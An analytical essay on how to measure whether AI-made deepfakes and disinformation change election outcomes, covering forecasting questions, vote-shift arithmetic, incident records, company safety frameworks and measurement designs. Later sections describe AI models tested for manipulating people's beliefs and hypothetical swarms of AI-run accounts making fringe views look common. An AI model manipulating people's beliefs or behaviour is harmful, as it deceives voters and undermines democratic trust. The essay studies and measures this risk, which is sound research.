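Forecasting platforms settle questions using resolution criteria, which define in advance what counts as a Yes. If the criteria require proof that a fake was decisive, the question will resolve No almost regardless of what happens. Forecasters who understand this will give it a low probability, which readers may mistake for a low probability of harm.

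### Questions about public statements

People who write forecasting questions often ask about something a person or company might announce, instead of whether disinformation changed the result. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025. The question resolved No. The final forecast was 1 percent, and 187 people had taken part.

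The forecast had been much higher earlier. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the combined forecast a baseline score, which averages its accuracy over the life of the question. If the event does not happen, a constant forecast of probability $p$ earns

$$100\,\bigl[1 + \log_2(1-p)\bigr] ,$$

which is zero at 50 percent. The score here was −51.7, about what a constant forecast of 65 percent would have earned.

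Forecasters were therefore too worried for at least part of the period, but their forecasts concerned only what politicians would say. The best-known suspected case, in Slovakia, could not have counted because Slovakia is not a G20 member in its own right. A defeated candidate can also wrongly blame a deepfake, or fail to mention one that did real damage.

Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such a fake would reach the front page of a major news source. The question drew 211 forecasters, had a final forecast of 75 percent, and resolved Yes. That answer reflects editors' choices and someone's judgement of what "real damage" means.

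Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) is a forecasting question about the 2024 US presidential election that an announcement by Meta would settle. Meta uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks of accounts that work together to mislead people about who runs them. The forecast was 66 percent when the question closed. Meta could announce a network that almost nobody had seen or fail to find a large one.

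### Four stricter tests

Writers of forecasting questions could require an official finding, a court annulment, an expert consensus or a published estimate of the effect that is larger than the winning margin. Each seems more reliable than a politician's complaint, but a question based on any of them can still resolve wrongly.

An official finding depends on some official having the job of making one. US intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump, but they said they had not assessed the effect on the result. A forecasting question that relied on their findings would have resolved No whatever that effect was. In other countries, a government whose side lost may be eager to find that interference decided the vote.

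A forecasting question about whether a court will annul an election is easy to resolve, but the answer mostly reflects what the law allows judges to do. Romania's 2024 ruling would have resolved such a question Yes, although the judges never estimated how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. Where courts require proof that the result changed, the question would probably resolve No even if a fake had decided the election.

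Experts may agree because they have good evidence or because they share the same assumptions. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, the World Economic Forum asked 1,490 experts to rate the severity of various risks, and misinformation and disinformation ranked first for the following two years. Later events could not prove that ranking right or wrong, because the experts were rating severity, not predicting specific events. According to the Munich Security Conference, AI disinformation through September 2024 was less common and had less impact than widely expected. That is also a judgement, since hardly anyone had measured the effect on votes.

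The most scientific of the four tests is whether a published estimate exceeds the margin, but chance can easily satisfy it. Suppose a fake has no effect in a race with a margin of 0.5 points, and each study of it has a standard error of 1 point. A single study has a 31 percent chance of producing an estimate above the margin. With five independent studies, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent.

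If the criteria instead required the whole 95 percent interval to lie above the margin, a study of this precision would meet them only about 3 times in 100 when the true effect was 0.6 points, which is enough to change the result. No rule for interpreting the estimates can help much when their error is larger than the margin.

A better forecasting question specifies a study that has not yet started and the quantity it will estimate. For example, forecasters could predict whether a registered panel survey will find that a fake reduced support for its target by more than 2 percentage points. They would be forecasting the study's result rather than the fake's actual effect, but the question would make that clear.

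### How many results a small shift would change

Estimating how many results changed is easier than determining whether a particular one did. Suppose that, in a large set of contests between two parties, A and B, 2.5 percent have margins under 1 point. In these close contests, A's lead is between −1 and +1 points, a range 2 points wide. If the leads are spread evenly over that range, a 0.2-point slice contains a tenth of the close contests, or 0.25 percent of all contests.

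A shift of 0.2 points against A reverses the contests that A would otherwise have won by less than 0.2. That is one slice, or 1 contest in 400. In general, if a share $q$ of contests have margins under $w$ points and the shift is $\delta$ points, with $\delta$ no larger than $w$, the share of results that change is

$$\frac{q\,\delta}{2w} .$$

The figure of 2.5 percent is realistic. In the 2022 US House elections, 11 of 435 contests, or 2.5 percent, had margins under 1 point. In 2024, six did, or 1.4 percent. A 0.2-point shift would therefore change about 1.1 seats at the 2022 rate and 0.6 at the 2024 rate.

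Because the effect would vary from district to district, nobody can identify the affected seats from the results alone, as anyone could if the shift were exactly 0.2 points everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation had helped Republicans in 2022 by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between districts. The table applies the bell-curve formula for a decisive event to the seven seats that Republicans won by less than a point.

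| District | Republican margin (points) | Chance that the operation was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 3rd | 0.17 | 54% |
| California 13th | 0.42 | 23% |
| Michigan 10th | 0.49 | 17% |
| New York 17th | 0.64 | 7% |
| Iowa 3rd | 0.69 | 5% |
| Arizona 1st | 0.88 | 1% |
| New York 22nd | 0.98 | under 1% |

The chances add up to an expected total of about 1.1 changed seats. If the effects were independent, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one seat had changed hands. Colorado is the only place where the operation would be more likely than not to have been decisive, and only slightly. Republicans won 222 seats and needed 218 for a majority, so the operation would almost certainly not have decided who controlled the House.

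The calculation depends most on the average shift, which nobody has measured for AI disinformation. If it is 0.02 points instead of 0.2, the estimate falls to 1 in 4,000. The calculation also assumes that the shift always favours the same side, since operations for opposing parties would partly cancel out, and that it is unrelated to how close the contest is. An operation that concentrated on races within 1 point and moved each by 0.2 points would change 1 in 10 of the contests it reached.

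Even a tiny average effect across many contests makes it likely that at least one result changes. If 10,000 contests had margins like those of the House in 2022, and each moved by 0.02 percentage points against one side, we should expect 2.5 changed results and a 92 percent chance of at least one. Most would be minor contests that no investigator would examine. A forecasting question such as "Will AI disinformation change an election result?" could therefore resolve No even if the true answer is Yes.

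### Incident records

Many researchers and companies learn about past harm from catalogues of cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 573* covers the Slovak recordings and states that they "may have influenced the election outcome". It lists the Slovak electorate and the country's democratic process among those harmed, but gives no margin and no estimate of how many votes the recordings changed.

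"May have influenced" is true of any event whose effect nobody has ruled out. The editors' notes also contain a stronger claim, with no supporting estimate, that a fake video about beer prices "likely influenced public opinion". The notes cover at least five fakes: the beer video, the recording about vote rigging, a false endorsement by the president, and two far-right videos with cloned voices. Someone who cites the record as evidence about "the Slovak deepfake" is therefore citing an entry that covers several events and doesn't specify which ones the counterfactual removes.

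The entry lists 11 news reports. They are good evidence that the fakes existed, but the number of reports about a few fakes doesn't show whether the fakes affected votes. One report was published before the election, with a headline that described Progressive Slovakia as leading the polls.

A more useful entry would give each fake's date, the contest, the known views and their source, the margin, and the number of voters who would have had to switch to reverse the result. It would also give any estimate of the effect with its uncertainty interval, or say that none exists. The entry for Slovakia would then show, next to the words "may have influenced", that 74,000 voters would have had to switch.

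#### Cases people remember because the target lost

People also choose which cases to record and discuss. Suppose 100 fakes each attack a candidate with an even chance of winning, none has any effect, and 50 of the candidates lose. If journalists cover 60 percent of the fakes whose targets lost and 10 percent of those whose targets won, a catalogue built from their reports will contain 30 defeats and 5 victories, and the fakes will seem to have an 86 percent success rate.

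Slovakia is the standard example partly because the targeted party lost. Far fewer people mention the fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, that circulated in November 2023, because he won re-election six months later. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to log fakes before the election result is known and keep every case.

#### Null results

Findings of no effect need similar care. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a fake reduced its target's support by 2 points and that it did nothing. A pair of ordinary polls has about a 7 percent chance of detecting a 2-point loss, so a null result is almost as likely if the loss is real (93 percent) as if it isn't (95 percent). After a null result, the probability of a real loss falls only from 50 to 49.5 percent. If the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, the probability would fall to 17 percent.

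A null result also applies only to the outcome and channel the researchers studied. Eady and colleagues' null result on Russian tweets and votes, for example, does not show whether the same campaign affected trust in the election.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, concludes that AI content can measurably change beliefs in experiments but that there is still little evidence of manipulation at scale, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The evidence is limited partly because few people have been able to look for it.

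### Manipulation in AI safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. These frameworks concern future models, so none requires proof that AI has already changed an election. The frameworks differ in how much evidence about persuasion they require.

#### The EU code of practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that their most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: "harmful manipulation", weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

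For each risk, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can draw on research literature, incident databases, expert panels, tests of the model and monitoring after release. The tests must meet scientific standards, which can include reporting statistical power and controlling for confounding. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate", so a company can comply without estimating how many votes its model might change.

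The code also requires companies to report serious incidents, even when they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, which is a much lower standard than proof. The listed incidents are failures of critical infrastructure, security breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Election manipulation is not listed separately, so it would probably have to qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights.

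#### OpenAI

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of its main risks, and its recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

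Under that definition, a changed election would count only if it led to a disaster such as a war or an economic collapse. Someone would have to show that the model changed the result and that the new government caused the disaster. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

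An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that persuasion may need a response from society as a whole, but the company is still responsible for its own part.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law. The framework covers election interference and influence operations under harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

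That preference is reasonable because how many votes a chatbot changes depends heavily on how many people use it and for what, and no test before release can show that. But OpenAI can monitor only what happens on its own systems. It can see that an account generated 10,000 political posts, but not who read them or how those readers voted.

The lack of an estimate is also hard to reconcile with the EU code, which requires an estimate and measurable risk levels for all four risks. The published framework sets levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, though it is only a summary of what OpenAI gives regulators. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, but for cybersecurity reasons.

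#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, keeps the level but describes it as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where severe additional harm could reasonably be expected compared with a world without generative AI.

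It is sensible to ask about expected harm because it can be large even if nobody can identify an affected election. The estimate of 1 changed result in 400 is an example of expected harm. However, Google doesn't say how large a change in beliefs would count as substantial, or how it would convert such a change into harm.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests how well a model can manipulate people and how readily the model tries to. The company measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison condition without AI. Afterwards it measures their attitudes again and gives them a chance to act on those attitudes.

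### How large is the harm?

Researchers disagree about the size of the danger partly because they have different harms in mind. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues argue that most people see little false content online and that a small group eager for it sees most of it. They think commentators blame social media for too many of society's problems. They recommend concentrating on heavily exposed people and on countries outside North America and Western Europe, where researchers know much less.

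Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply a similar argument to AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but there was already more of it than anyone had time to read. Voters also have firm loyalties, and a more polished fake doesn't necessarily persuade more people than a crude one.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues disagree in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). They focus on effects that build up over years, such as the false belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Many people who held that belief had heard it from politicians and on television, so low exposure to untrustworthy websites is weak evidence that misinformation does little harm.

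In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues consider the future risks of large groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, join online communities and adjust to the replies they receive. Their main concern is that these swarms could make a rare opinion look common. The swarms could also fill the web with material that later AI models learn from.

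The evidence so far favours the sceptics on short campaigns and single fakes, but it is less helpful for judging slower harms. Access to the Russian television channel NTV had a large effect on the 1999 vote, which suggests that long exposure to a popular source can matter a lot, but eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot barely changed opinions. Neither case closely resembles a swarm, and the warnings about swarms are still mostly predictions.

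Someone who rarely sees false posts may still come to believe that most of their neighbours hold extreme views, or that the last election was corrupt. Better exposure data alone therefore won't settle the dispute, and researchers also have to measure those beliefs directly and repeatedly.

### Measurements to arrange before the vote

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) brought 16 investigators and researchers together to find ways to measure how generative AI changes what people read and hear. It was concerned that governments acting without measurements may neglect the biggest problems or make matters worse. Most of the useful measurements have to be ready before an election, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

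Platforms and researchers could agree in advance on what data the platforms will preserve and release if a fake appears. At a minimum, this would include daily counts, by region and age group, of people who saw the fake, a copy of it, or a chatbot answer that repeated it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to elections, but a team that applies only after a fake appears is unlikely to have the data in time for a court case.

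Researchers can question members of a standing survey panel within hours of a fake's release and again after the vote. If members agree beforehand to share what appears in their feeds, researchers can also repeat the study that Eady and colleagues carried out by luck in 2016. A panel of a few thousand people would still be too small to detect effects of a few tenths of a percentage point in the vote, but researchers could use it to put an upper limit on the damage.

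A randomised holdout is a random group of users for whom a company leaves a feature switched off. For example, a platform could stop recommending political posts from unfamiliar accounts to 1 percent of its users for a year, so the group would already be in place when a fake appeared. With a million American adults in the holdout and many more outside it, public voting records could reveal a difference in turnout between the two groups as small as 0.14 percentage points.

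Effects on choice of candidate are harder to detect, because only a survey can measure that choice. If 3 percent of people switch during the study, detecting a 0.2-point shift in the margin takes about 470,000 people in each group. No ordinary survey is that large, but a platform could combine short surveys from many elections to find the average shift, then use it to estimate how many results change in total.

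Researchers can measure trust in elections, belief in specific false claims and willingness to accept defeat with much smaller samples. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in trust between two groups takes about 1,570 people per group. If researchers survey the same people before and after the event, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, about 940 per group are enough.

False claims that someone swung an election can also damage trust. In experiments after the 2018 US midterms, Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues found that unsupported claims of voter fraud reduced confidence in elections, and that adding fact checks did not clearly restore it (*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*). Warnings about disinformation can do similar harm. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Andreas Jungherr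 and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that sweeping warnings lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and raised support for restricting speech.

Incident databases and newsrooms could test their own wording in the same way. They would randomly assign readers to three groups. The first would read that a fake "may have influenced the outcome", the second that nobody has estimated its effect, and the third how many voters would have had to switch their votes for the result to change. All three groups would then be asked how much they trust the election result and how many votes they think the fake moved.
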